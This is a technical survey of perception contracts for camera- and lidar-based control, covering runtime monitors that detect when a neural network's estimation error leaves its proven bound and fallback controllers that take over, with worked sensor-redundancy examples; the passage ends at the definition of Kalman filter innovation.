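# Runtime detection of perception contract violations and switching to fallback control

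## Perception contracts, runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Many vehicles and robots steer using learned perception. A neural network estimates a few quantities, such as position and heading, from camera images or laser scans, and a controller acts on those estimates. Engineers can sometimes prove that the machine will stay safe if the error in the estimates stays within a stated bound. This assumed bound is called a perception contract. Runtime detection of a violation means checking, while the machine is moving, whether the error is still within the bound. If it is not, a simpler controller that does not need the network takes over.

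### A camera, an estimate and an error

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, built a simulated case in which the parts are easy to see. An aircraft taxis down a runway at constant speed in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Three numbers make up its state x: its distance from the centre line, its heading relative to the runway, and its speed. Encoders on board measure the speed reliably. The other two numbers come from a camera and a neural network, whose output is the state estimate x̂. The perception error is the difference between the truth and the estimate:

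e = x − x̂

If the aircraft is 3 m to the right of the centre line and the network estimates 2 m, the position error is 1 m. The aircraft must stay within 6 m of the centre line, and its controller can tolerate position errors of up to 1.3 m and heading errors of up to 7 degrees.

Errors matter because they go round a loop. In 2022 Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, wrote that loop as four functions. A sensor s turns the true state and the surrounding conditions c, such as light and weather, into an image. Perception h turns the image into an estimate, the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics f turn the present state and the command into the next state:

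x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), c))))

A wrong estimate leads to a wrong command, which moves the vehicle somewhere it should not be, and the camera takes its next picture from there.

Engineers usually know f and g well enough to analyse them mathematically, but the other two functions are much harder to analyse. One of the systems that Hsieh and colleagues studied was a lane-keeping car whose network, LaneNet, takes a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels as input. The perception software reduces the nearly 400,000 numbers in that image to one distance and one angle. Nobody has an equation for how drizzle or a wet road changes those pixels.

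### The premise in the proof

A common way to prove safety is to find an invariant, a set R of safe states such that one step of the loop from any state in R ends in R. A vehicle that starts in R then never leaves it. If perception is perfect, proving this is a control theory problem. A real network gives the controller an estimate x̂ instead of the true state x, so the step must end in R for every estimate the network might produce.

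A perception contract limits what those estimates can be. In the definition that Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use, it is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state in R and every environment in a stated range, the network's actual estimate lies in M(x).
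- Correctness: for every state in R and every estimate in M(x), the resulting command keeps the next state in R.

The contract can also be stated in terms of errors. If ε(x) is the set of differences between x and the estimates in M(x), the contract requires the error e to lie in ε(x) at every moment. A violation is any moment when e is outside ε(x).

Software tools can check correctness, which concerns the controller and the physics, while conformance concerns the network and the world. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) proved in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that a system is safe if its perception meets the contract and the model of the environment covers the real one. But they were explicit that no one can prove conformance. Engineers can only test it, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true state.

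For the taxiing aircraft, the error bound is a box of 1.3 m by 7 degrees everywhere on the runway. When the estimate puts the aircraft 4 m from the centre line, the true distance is at most 5.3 m, so the aircraft is certainly on the runway. When the estimate is 5 m, the true distance could be 6.3 m, which is past the runway edge at 6 m. To guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway, the controller has to keep the estimated distance below 4.7 m, so it can't use the full width.

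Astorga and colleagues let the error bound depend on the state, because an error matters only if it leads to a bad action. A car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than a car at the edge of the lane. The tolerable error also depends on the property being proved. Their first invariant for a lane-keeping car required it to move closer to the centre line at every step. This left no room for error close to the line, since even a very accurate network will sometimes place the car on the wrong side of it. They relaxed the requirement so that it applied only further out, which made a usable contract possible.

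### Why the proof lapses in the rain

The taxiing network was trained on 40,000 labelled images, all from clear mornings. Sinha and colleagues ran 20 simulations with an ordinary tracking controller and no fallback. Each simulation began in clear weather, with small but nonzero errors. Rain started at 20 seconds, the estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

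The safety theorem was still true in the rain, but its condition no longer held. It has the form "if the error stays inside the bound, the aircraft stays on the runway", and the error had left the bound. The aircraft might still stay on the runway, but the theorem no longer guaranteed it. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states a general rule for such systems, which is that a guarantee about a model applies to the real machine only under the assumptions that link the two. One example is the assumption that the data in operation follow the same distribution as the data used in design.

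More testing before deployment is of limited help. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimates conformance by sampling states and conditions and counting how often the network's output falls inside the bound. By the inequality the paper uses, about 23,000 samples are enough for 99% confidence that the true conformance rate is at most one percentage point below the measured rate. But this result applies only to the mix of conditions sampled, so samples taken only on clear mornings can't show how often the network conforms in rain. The rate is also an average. At ten estimates a second, 99% conformance still allows one violation every ten seconds, or the same number concentrated on a single stretch of runway.

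Miao and colleagues used a driving simulator to separate failures caused by perception from failures caused by the controller. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios in which a car follows another car along a lane. When the controllers received the true state, all 54 scenarios ended safely. When they received estimates from real perception networks, 45 ended in a collision or a departure from the lane. Those 45 were all the scenarios with fog and rain; the nine in clear weather ended safely. The results show that perception errors can cause a crash even when the controller is safe given the true state. Because the weather was deliberately extreme, 45 out of 54 is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary driving.

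### Monitor, alarm and fallback

A runtime monitor runs alongside the controller and raises an alarm when the evidence suggests that an assumption has failed. On the taxiing aircraft, it scores how different the current image looks from the training images at each time step, and it raises the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which Sinha and colleagues set using 100 recorded runs. The alarm switches control to the fallback controller, which brakes. Braking needs no camera, and an aircraft that has stopped on the runway stays there safely whatever the network outputs. States like this form a recovery set, in which the fallback controller can keep the system safe indefinitely without the failed perception.

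A monitor can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. If rain pushes the position error past 1.3 m and no alarm comes in time, the monitor has missed the violation, and the aircraft keeps steering by an estimate that its safety proof does not cover. If the aircraft brakes although the error never left the bound, the alarm was false. Braking on an empty runway harms nobody, but it stops the aircraft from doing its job. A monitor that always raised the alarm would miss no violations, but it would never let the aircraft taxi. An alarm can also come late, and the detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to the alarm. Sinha and colleagues allow no delay, so an alarm must come no later than the first time step at which the error is outside the bound.

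The contract constrains e, the difference between the estimate and the true state. The aircraft needs the network because the true state is unknown in operation, so a monitor has to work from indirect evidence rather than compute e and compare it with 1.3 m.

### From Simplex to perception contracts

Pairing an untrusted component with a trusted one predates deep learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described the Simplex architecture, in which a verified controller can take over from a more capable but less trusted one. Because shutting down a plant is costly, they wanted operators to be able to install new control software while the plant ran, even if the software had faults. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied Simplex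 to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha and colleagues assumed that the state of the plant was observable, which is reasonable for a factory with many gauges but not for a camera-steered aircraft in the rain.

Perception contracts came from a different line of work, on verification. In their 2022 proofs, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the network with a simple stand-in that gives a set of possible estimates for each true state. They centred each set using regression on the network's real outputs, then made it as large as safety permitted. They could verify the loop with the stand-in, but acknowledged that they could not verify that the stand-in covered the real network, so they measured how often the two agreed. Agreement was above 90% in parts of the state space but, oddly, could be poor in some of the safest states, such as when a car was in the middle of its lane and aligned with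 it.

The 2023 paper by Astorga and colleagues introduced the name "perception contract" and a method for automatically learning contracts as small decision trees. It also proposed using the contracts for runtime monitoring. The authors argued that checking estimates against the contract is a stronger test than checking whether the vehicle is currently safe. A car with a bad estimate may stay safe on a dry road, but an estimate that meets the contract would also have kept the car safe at other speeds and on a wet surface. This monitoring works only where something else measures the true state, for example on a test track with enough position sensors.

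Public roads offer nothing of the kind, and Miao and colleagues conclude that a contract by itself cannot be used for monitoring in operation. Their method instead inverts the map. It takes an estimate, finds all the true states that could have produced it, and acts on the most dangerous one. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had used a similar inversion to land a quadcopter, which took a second, more accurate measurement of the landing pad when the first left too much uncertainty. In the driving experiment, Miao and colleagues' method made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the other 12, the set of candidate states did not always contain the true one. A second network had learned this set from data, so the conformance problem had moved from the first network to the second.

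### Contracts in 2025 and 2026

The early contracts required the system to stay inside a set. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extended them to stability, meaning that the system also converges to its target. A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from its target, and if V decreases along every possible path, the system must reach it. A Lyapunov perception contract, which includes the older contracts as a special case, is again a map M that covers all the network's outputs. The second condition is now that V must keep decreasing while the system is outside the target region, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

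This version is useful for monitoring because its algorithm also finds the conditions under which the contract holds. The algorithm starts with a wide range of environmental conditions, builds a contract and tests it. If the test fails, it shrinks the range and tries again. The final range is one way to define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The test case was a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 m out and has to come within 3.6 m of its reference path. The safe conditions formed an irregular shape, so separate limits on each factor would not describe them well. However, the search covered only two factors at a time, brightness and sun angle in one set of images and brightness and snow in another. The analysis would not cover weather that nobody had thought to include.

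Other recent methods take the error bound as given and use it to verify or design controllers. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks whether a controller stays safe under the worst sequence of errors that the bound permits. *VISION-SLS* (2026) plans a path and a controller together, with a hard guarantee provided that the error bound is valid. On a benchmark with a small racing car, it was safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method.

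Papers often don't state that proviso. In Li and colleagues' survey of 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, sensing and perception together made up 8.5% of the assumptions, and perception assumptions were less common for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees. This is a practical obstacle to designing monitors, because an alarm has to be defined against a stated bound.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point out that earlier work on perception contracts had not examined what happens when images come from a different distribution than the one used to build the contract. They propose collecting runs in the new environment and computing the probability that it still fits the verified model, so that the safety claim weakens gradually instead of lapsing all at once. The calculation is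 done before deployment and requires data in which the true state is known. An airport could use it to check whether a system verified on clear mornings is fit for a rainy season, but it would not help an aircraft respond to rain that begins while it is moving down the runway.

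## What counts as a violation

When rain began in the taxiing simulations, the estimates degraded, the camera images stopped resembling the clear mornings in the training set, and the aircraft headed for the edge of the runway. If the designers had approved the aircraft only for dry weather, it had also left its operational design domain. Any of these four events could trigger an alarm. They often happen together, but none of them implies another.

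### Four separate conditions

| Condition | Definition | What a direct check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The error e = x − x̂ lies outside ε(x) | The true state |
| OOD input | The image does not come from the distribution that produced the training images | A description of that distribution |
| ODD exit | The weather, place, speed or another listed condition lies outside the stated limits | Measurements of those conditions |
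| Danger | With its present perception and controller, the vehicle will reach a failure state within a set time | The true state and the behaviour of the whole loop |

Engineers write down the error bound and the ODD, so both can have definite boundaries, but the training distribution has none. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) pointed out that only the training images themselves are certain to belong to it. When they brightened ordinary photographs in three steps, the first step lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, and they could find no objective reason to call those pictures either out-of-distribution or in-distribution.

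They argued that monitors should instead be judged on out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, which are inputs that this particular model gets wrong. If f(z) is the model's answer for image z and Ω(z) is the correct one, the model's scope is the set of images with f(z) = Ω(z). This definition works for naming the object in a photograph, but a position estimate is never exactly right. Under a perception contract, "wrong" therefore has to mean "outside ε(x)", and an OMS input is one that produces a violation. Usage is not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as out of scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output normally relies on, even if the output is accurate.

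The table's definition of danger follows Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*. They also simulated an aircraft taxiing by camera. They counted leaving the runway as failure and worked out, for each starting state, whether the aircraft would do so within 8 seconds when steered by its network.

### How the conditions come apart

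One kind of violation occurs when the network misreads a familiar image. Guérin and colleagues reported 93.7% accuracy on unaltered test photographs of the same kind as the training set, so the network was wrong on about one in sixteen. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images will probably accept all of these. Gupta and colleagues found a more dangerous case, in which a network mistook painted runway markings for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway.

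A network can classify a strange image correctly. After the first brightening step, the network was still right about 80% of the time. Even at the strongest setting, where accuracy was 37.9%, it recognised a washed-out image of a cat.

Perception errors can stay small even when conditions fall outside the operational design domain (ODD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD allowed only clear daylight without fog. The network still located the runway accurately in 70.7% of the images with heavy artificial fog added, compared with 79.8% without it.

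In one run by Gupta and colleagues, the network's error exceeded their threshold, but the aircraft stayed on the runway. A large error can be harmless, for example when it makes the aircraft steer harder towards the centre line.

Danger can also arise without a violation, for example if the brakes fail or another aircraft crosses the runway. Gupta and colleagues reported a run in which the aircraft ran off the runway even though the error was below their threshold. A valid contract rules this out, because no error inside ε(x) can take the aircraft out of the invariant set R. Their threshold didn't provide this guarantee, because it was a single number for the whole runway and wasn't derived from the control loop.

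### Monitors for the ODD, the training distribution and the model

Dario and colleagues sorted monitors into three types by what each one examines:

- An ODD monitor compares the operating conditions with written limits. It usually needs other sensors, such as satellite positioning. Because it mostly applies explicit rules, engineers can verify it.
- An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data before the network processes it.
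- An OMS monitor examines the network's internal values or its output for signs that the answer is wrong.

This changes the label on many existing methods. Researchers usually call a score computed from a network's hidden layers an OOD score, but Dario and colleagues class it as OMS monitoring. An odd value in a hidden layer may come from a strange image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

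They drew the training distribution as a region inside the ODD because engineers are supposed to collect data that represent the ODD, though they noted that the definitions don't require this. For their own training data, they used LARD, a public collection of runway images. Only 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images met their ODD limits, so they deleted the rest before training.

The network was YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that draws a box around the runway. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, or if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was less than 70% of the area they covered together.

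The researchers built one simple monitor of each type. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a landing cone, which ran from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on descent angle and attitude. The OOD monitor measured four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor stored the ranges of values that the network's last layer produced for correct detections and rejected detections whose values fell outside those ranges. The results below are percentages of all test images.

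| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Dario and colleagues concluded that the types complement each other, since the gain from combining them was close to the sum of the separate gains. However, the network was wrong on 20.2% of all the images, 22% of those the ODD monitor rejected and 21% of those the OOD monitor rejected, so rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught almost as many errors. On this test set, leaving the landing cone or having unusual brightness was therefore very weak evidence of an error. The OMS monitor did better, with the network wrong on 38% of the images it rejected. With all three monitors running, the network had read about three-quarters of the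 rejected images correctly.

A second test used artificially corrupted images. In the heaviest fog, the OOD monitor caught nearly all the errors, but it also rejected 94% of the images the network read correctly. The ODD excluded fog, but the ODD monitor could not detect it because the dataset had no weather records and the monitor checked only position and attitude. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of the images, and the OMS monitor caught only about one in seventeen of those failures. Dario and colleagues considered a high rejection rate acceptable for rare corruptions, but judged that the monitors left the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

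None of the three types of violation covers whether the aircraft is in danger. The 70% overlap rule was deliberately strict, but it was not based on an analysis of how much error a landing controller can tolerate.

### How wide to make the bound

A perception contract ties the threshold to a controller, but the designer still has some freedom in setting it. Sinha and colleagues treat the size of the bound as a tuning parameter. Widening the bound makes normal control more cautious, because the controller has to allow for every error inside it, while narrowing it triggers the fallback more often.

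The taxiing aircraft has an error bound of 1.3 m, so the controller has to keep the estimated distance from the centre line below 4.7 m. A bound of 3 m would reduce this limit to 3 m, half of the available width. A bound of 0.3 m would raise it to 5.7 m, but errors that are normal in clear weather might then exceed the bound and stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

Conformance requires the contract's bound to be wide enough to cover the errors that the network makes in good conditions, and correctness requires it to be narrow enough that the controller can tolerate any error within it. In their work on automatic landing, Li and colleagues noted that a very loose description of the network's output was easy to satisfy but could be useless for proving safety. Sometimes no bound meets both requirements, and the designer has to improve the network, change the controller or settle for a weaker property.

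Miao and colleagues measured both drawbacks in their driving experiment, in which the controller acted on the most dangerous state compatible with the estimate. This caution added only 2.8% on average to the travel time in the scenarios it made safe. On one bend, though, the set of possible states became wide and the car steered much more sharply than it needed to. The sets were also sometimes too narrow, and contained the true state in only 91.2% of the test data. Wider sets would have contained it more often, but would also have caused sharp steering more often.

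An error bound that varies with the state eases the trade-off. Gupta and colleagues tried two fixed error thresholds, one twice the other, and neither correctly identified the states from which the aircraft left the runway.

### One bad frame or a lasting error

Sinha and colleagues count a violation from the first time step at which the error leaves the bound. Under this rule, even a brief violation can permanently end normal control, because the aircraft in their system does not return to it after an alarm.

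A single bad estimate usually moves a vehicle very little. Suppose an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s receives ten estimates a second, and a bad one makes it turn at 10 degrees per second. After one bad estimate, its heading is off by 1 degree and it has moved less than a centimetre sideways, which the next good estimate can correct. If the same error lasts 3 seconds, the heading is off by 30 degrees and the aircraft has moved about 3.8 m sideways, more than half the distance from the centre line to the edge.

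Research on road vehicles also suggests that how long an error lasts matters. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that losing track of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error over the same period. They ran driving software in a simulator and hid the vehicle ahead from it at random, varying how much of the time the software could detect that vehicle and how long the gaps lasted on average. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, studied false detections using recordings of traffic on German motorways. A car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there can be hit from behind, but in those recordings the false detection had to last more than a second to have noticeable consequences.

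A monitor still can't simply ignore short errors. The usual proof takes one step at a time and requires every step to end in R, and at the edge of R, one bad command may be enough to leave it. To tolerate errors lasting up to, say, half a second, a designer has to calculate how far the vehicle could move in that time under the worst commands, then keep it at least that far inside R. This reduces the space the vehicle can use, as a wider bound does.

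Counting only large errors in single frames can also miss a hazard that builds up across frames. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for automated driving, gives the example of a car waiting to turn left. Repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can produce a wrong estimate of its speed, so the car turns when it should wait. A contract on position alone might allow each of those errors, so it also needs to limit the error in estimated speed.

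Another option is to make the response to one bad frame small. In the system that Gupta and colleagues built, each suspicious image reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s, and normal control resumes with the next image that passes. One false alarm therefore barely slows the aircraft. The drawback is that, at the 25 images a second their software could process, stopping from 5 m/s would take about 20 seconds.

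### Monitoring the contract or monitoring danger

The main argument for monitoring the contract is that the safety proof stops applying when the contract is violated. A violation can also occur early enough that the fallback controller still has room to act. For example, if the camera fails when the aircraft is on the centre line, the error may exceed the bound while there are still 6 m of runway on either side.

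The objection is that many violations would have done no harm. Over 80% of the runs that Sinha and colleagues' monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, so some of the stops were unnecessary. Errors in other components can also be harmless. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024), on software that predicts how other road users will move, includes a case in which the software wrongly expects parked cars to turn. Such errors do not always lead the robot to a bad decision. For this reason, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argued in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that roboticists should assess the competence of the whole system, not just the learned model.

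Oboril and colleagues give a precise test of whether an error matters. For a car following another, an error that makes the gap look too large is relevant to safety if

d_perceived > d_safe > d_real

where d_safe is the minimum safe following distance. Suppose the safe distance is 50 m and the real gap is 40 m. If the car perceives 45 m, it still brakes, and the error of 5 m changes nothing. If it perceives 55 m, it does not brake. When the real gap is 200 m, even an error of 100 m is irrelevant. Oboril and colleagues then estimate the collision rate by multiplying the rate of relevant errors by the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a crash. The multiplication assumes that the two are independent. Heavy rain could break that assumption, since it can blind a camera and lengthen braking distances at the same time.

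Monitoring danger directly should avoid alarms about harmless errors, but it requires more information. Whether a state is dangerous depends on the controller, the speed and the surroundings, so a change to any of them can make the monitor outdated. It also depends on the vehicle's true position, which the failing perception was supposed to provide. Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise danger from the same camera image that the steering network used. Its mistakes clustered at the boundary between safe and dangerous states, where two nearly identical images could lead to opposite outcomes. It also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which none of its training runways had.

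*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) suggests a compromise in which the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle is used to decide where in the state space a perception error is dangerous, and monitors are built for those regions. The paper found that researchers had not yet tried this for monitoring learned perception. A contract with a state-dependent bound is similar, because the analysis of the control loop determines how much error each state can tolerate. Such a bound still allows for the worst case, so some alarms will be unnecessary. But where the safety claim rests on a proof, the contract violation is the right event to detect, even if the vehicle looks safe. An estimate of danger is more useful for deciding how hard to brake after an alarm.

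## Checking an error bound without knowing the true state

A vehicle in operation does not know its true state x, but it can rule out some states. The contract limits which states could have produced the current estimate, and a second source, such as a laser scanner (lidar) or a satellite receiver, limits where the vehicle or an obstacle can be. Sometimes the two limits together are enough to determine whether the error is within the bound.

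Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four kinds of indirect evidence of a perception error: disagreement between sensors, conflict with domain knowledge such as Newton's laws, inconsistency over time, and unusual activity inside the neural network. Only the last depends on how the network works. The others compare the network's output with other information, and under stated assumptions such a comparison can prove an error.

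### Two sets and three verdicts

For a single quantity such as distance, ε(x) is the largest error that the contract allows when the true value is x. Let C be the set of true values compatible with both the estimate and the contract:

C = {x : |x̂ − x| ≤ ε(x)}

Miao and colleagues call this set the preimage of the contract. Let T be the set of values compatible with a trusted source, meaning a source whose error stays within a known tolerance. The true value therefore lies in T, and it lies in C exactly when the perception error is within the bound. A monitor can calculate both sets and compare them.

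| Relation between the sets | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T and C have no value in common | Violation proved | The true value is in T, so it cannot be in C |
| T lies entirely inside C | Compliance proved | Wherever in T the true value is, the error is inside the bound |
| T lies partly inside C | No verdict | The true value may be in C or outside it |

*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines monitors for partly observable systems in the same way. A monitor outputs "true" or "false" only when the observations so far determine the answer, and "?" otherwise.

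Both proofs depend on the trusted source. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) therefore adds a fourth verdict for observations that contradict the monitor's assumptions. Suppose a lidar reading proves a violation, and a tenth of a second later the next reading shows the car ahead 20 m farther away. No car moves that fast, so the lidar's error must have exceeded its tolerance, and the earlier proof no longer holds. Under the paper's definitions, new observations can never change "true" to "false" or the reverse, but they can replace either with the fourth verdict.

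### A camera beside a lidar

Suppose a car's camera estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with an error bound of 5% of the true distance, and a lidar measures the same distance to within 0.5 m. The camera reads 40 m. At the two ends of C, the error exactly equals the bound:

40 − x = 0.05x, so x = 40/1.05 ≈ 38.1 m

x − 40 = 0.05x, so x = 40/0.95 ≈ 42.1 m

C therefore runs from 38.1 m to 42.1 m. It extends slightly further above 40 m than below because 5% of a longer distance is a larger error. The verdict depends on the lidar reading.

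| Lidar reading | T | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 41 m | 40.5 to 41.5 m | Compliance proved |
| 42 m | 41.5 to 42.5 m | No verdict |
| 44 m | 43.5 to 44.5 m | Violation proved |

When the lidar reads 42 m, the true distance could be 42.4 m. The camera's reading would then be 2.4 m too short, which violates the contract's 2.12 m bound. The true distance could also be 41.8 m, in which case the camera's error would be 1.8 m and within its bound. Both sensors could give the same readings in either case, so the monitor cannot prove a violation.

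A violation can go undetected only if the true distance is at most 1 m outside C, because the lidar may be off by 0.5 m and the monitor has to allow another 0.5 m around its reading. Beyond that, here above 43.1 m or below 37.1 m, the two sets never overlap and the monitor always proves the violation. For smaller violations, detection depends on which way the lidar errs.

The designer has to decide what the car does when there is no verdict. If the car treats this as an alarm, it misses no violations but sometimes brakes for an error inside the bound. If it carries on, every alarm is genuine but some small violations go unnoticed. The designer can also prove the controller safe for a wider bound, in this case 5% plus 1.05 m, and raise the alarm only when the original C and T do not overlap. The proof then covers every error that does not trigger the alarm, but the wider bound requires the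 car to drive more cautiously.

A more precise lidar would leave fewer cases undecided, while a coarse source may decide very few. C is about 4 m wide. If the trusted source is accurate only to within ±3 m, T is 6 m wide and can never fit inside C, so the monitor can never prove compliance. It can prove a violation only if the source reads more than 45.1 m or less than 35.1 m.

Most contracts bound several quantities, and one source may not measure them all. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) points out that a single monitor for all of a proof's assumptions is difficult to build, but designers can separate out parts they can monitor. On the taxiing aircraft, for instance, a satellite receiver could check the 1.3 m position bound and a gyroscope could check the 7 degree heading bound. Breaking either bound would violate the contract, so both checks would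 have to succeed to prove compliance.

### When the bound comes from data

The set C is easy to calculate when the contract is a simple percentage, but real networks rarely have such a formula. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* describes how to learn the set instead. An inverse perception contract maps the vehicle's state and the perceived value to a set that should contain the true value. In the paper, a neural network outputs this set as an ellipsoid, and the contract's error rate is the probability that the true value lies outside it. An ellipsoid covering the whole room would always contain the true value but would be useless, so training penalises ellipsoids for being large as well as for excluding the true value.

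In the landing test, the quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high on a marked pad. A motion-capture system measured the quadcopter's position accurately, but the quadcopter had to find the pad by camera. On the test data, the ellipsoid excluded the true value less than 0.2% of the time. The camera could take 60 images a second, so an error rate of 0.2% would produce a wrong ellipsoid about every eight seconds.

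The paper also proves an upper limit on the error rate that holds with high confidence if new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Rain can violate this condition. The limit includes a term proportional to the square root of the number of network parameters divided by the number of training examples, so it gives no useful guarantee for a large network trained on few examples.

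A learned ellipsoid can therefore replace C, but not T. If the ellipsoid does not overlap the set allowed by a trusted lidar, the true value is outside the ellipsoid, and a controller that relies on the ellipsoid has lost its guarantee.

### How many sources a monitor needs

If no source can be fully trusted, the monitor has to compare sources with each other. When two sources differ by more than their tolerances allow, at least one is faulty. This comparison detects a fault but does not identify which source is faulty.

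Suppose that at most t sources are faulty, and that a faulty source always disagrees with a sound one. Then t + 1 sources are enough to detect a fault, because at least one is sound and will disagree with any faulty one. Identifying the faulty sources requires 2t + 1, because with only 2t, half could report one value and half another, with no way to tell which half was right. For example, if at most one source can be faulty, two sources are enough to detect a fault and three are enough to identify the faulty source.

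Detecting a fault is enough if the fallback controller brakes without using any of the sensors. If it steers by lidar, the vehicle must also identify the camera as the faulty sensor. Designs that trust the lidar simply assume this, so two sources can be enough where identifying the faulty one would otherwise take three. Perception Simplex, a runtime assurance design, uses a second, simpler obstacle detector to check a learned one.

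*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts results from 1960s research on computers whose processors test one another. A system is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module when no more than t are faulty. This requires at least 2t + 1 modules, at least t tests of each module by other modules, and enough tests linking different groups of modules.

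Their example has five processors in a ring, each testing the next. Five processors could be enough to identify two faults, but here each has only one tester, and a faulty processor may report anything about its neighbour. Two different pairs of faulty processors can therefore produce identical test results, so the ring can identify only one fault. A larger ring would have the same limit, but adding tests would help.

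In a car, the modules also measure different things. Antonante and colleagues describe a localisation system in which satellite positioning and a lidar map give the car's position, while cameras and motion sensors give only its movement since the last reading. To compare the two kinds of output, a monitor has to calculate the movement between two successive positions.

### Redundancy in a simulated car

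In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tested the idea in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. A camera, a lidar and a radar each produced a list of obstacles, and a fourth module combined the lists. For each of the six pairs of lists, the monitor checked whether the number of obstacles in the shared field of view was the same, whether matched obstacles were within 2.5 m of each other, and whether they had the same label, such as "pedestrian". It ran all 18 tests every 0.3 seconds.

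The number of faults that this system can always identify depends on how reliable the tests are.

| Behaviour of each test | Faults always identifiable |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever any of the faults it checks for is present | Up to 5 |
| It may pass if all the faults it checks for are present together | Up to 3 |
| It may pass even if only one of them is present | None |

In the middle row, two detectors make the same mistake. If a camera and a lidar both miss a pedestrian, their obstacle counts match and the test passes. The last row is the easiest kind of test to build, but it provides no guarantee. The 2.5 m test shows why reliability matters, since two detectors that are each wrong by 4 m in the same direction agree perfectly.

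The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever any test failed, correctly determined whether something was wrong in 89% of test samples. A probabilistic model that looked for the most likely set of faults did so in 77%, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. That model was the best at identifying which outputs were wrong and how, with 96.7% of its individual classifications correct. Such a high figure is easy to reach because most possible faults are absent at any given moment. The model found only 67% of the output faults that were present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real.

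Antonante and colleagues also simulated a deer crossing the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten further runs, at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor raised the alarm an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision and gave no false alarms.

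In the first run, however, the alarm then stopped for a few metres. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and neither the lidar nor the camera detected it. Their obstacle lists matched, so every test passed. A car that braked at the first alarm and kept braking would have stopped in time, but one that braked only during the alarm would have released the brakes while the deer was still ahead.

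### Agreement with the dynamics over time

A vehicle can also compare perception with its own past. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements over time, predicts the next measurement from the last estimate and a model of the vehicle's motion. The difference between the actual measurement z and the prediction ẑ is called the innovation:

ν = z − ẑ

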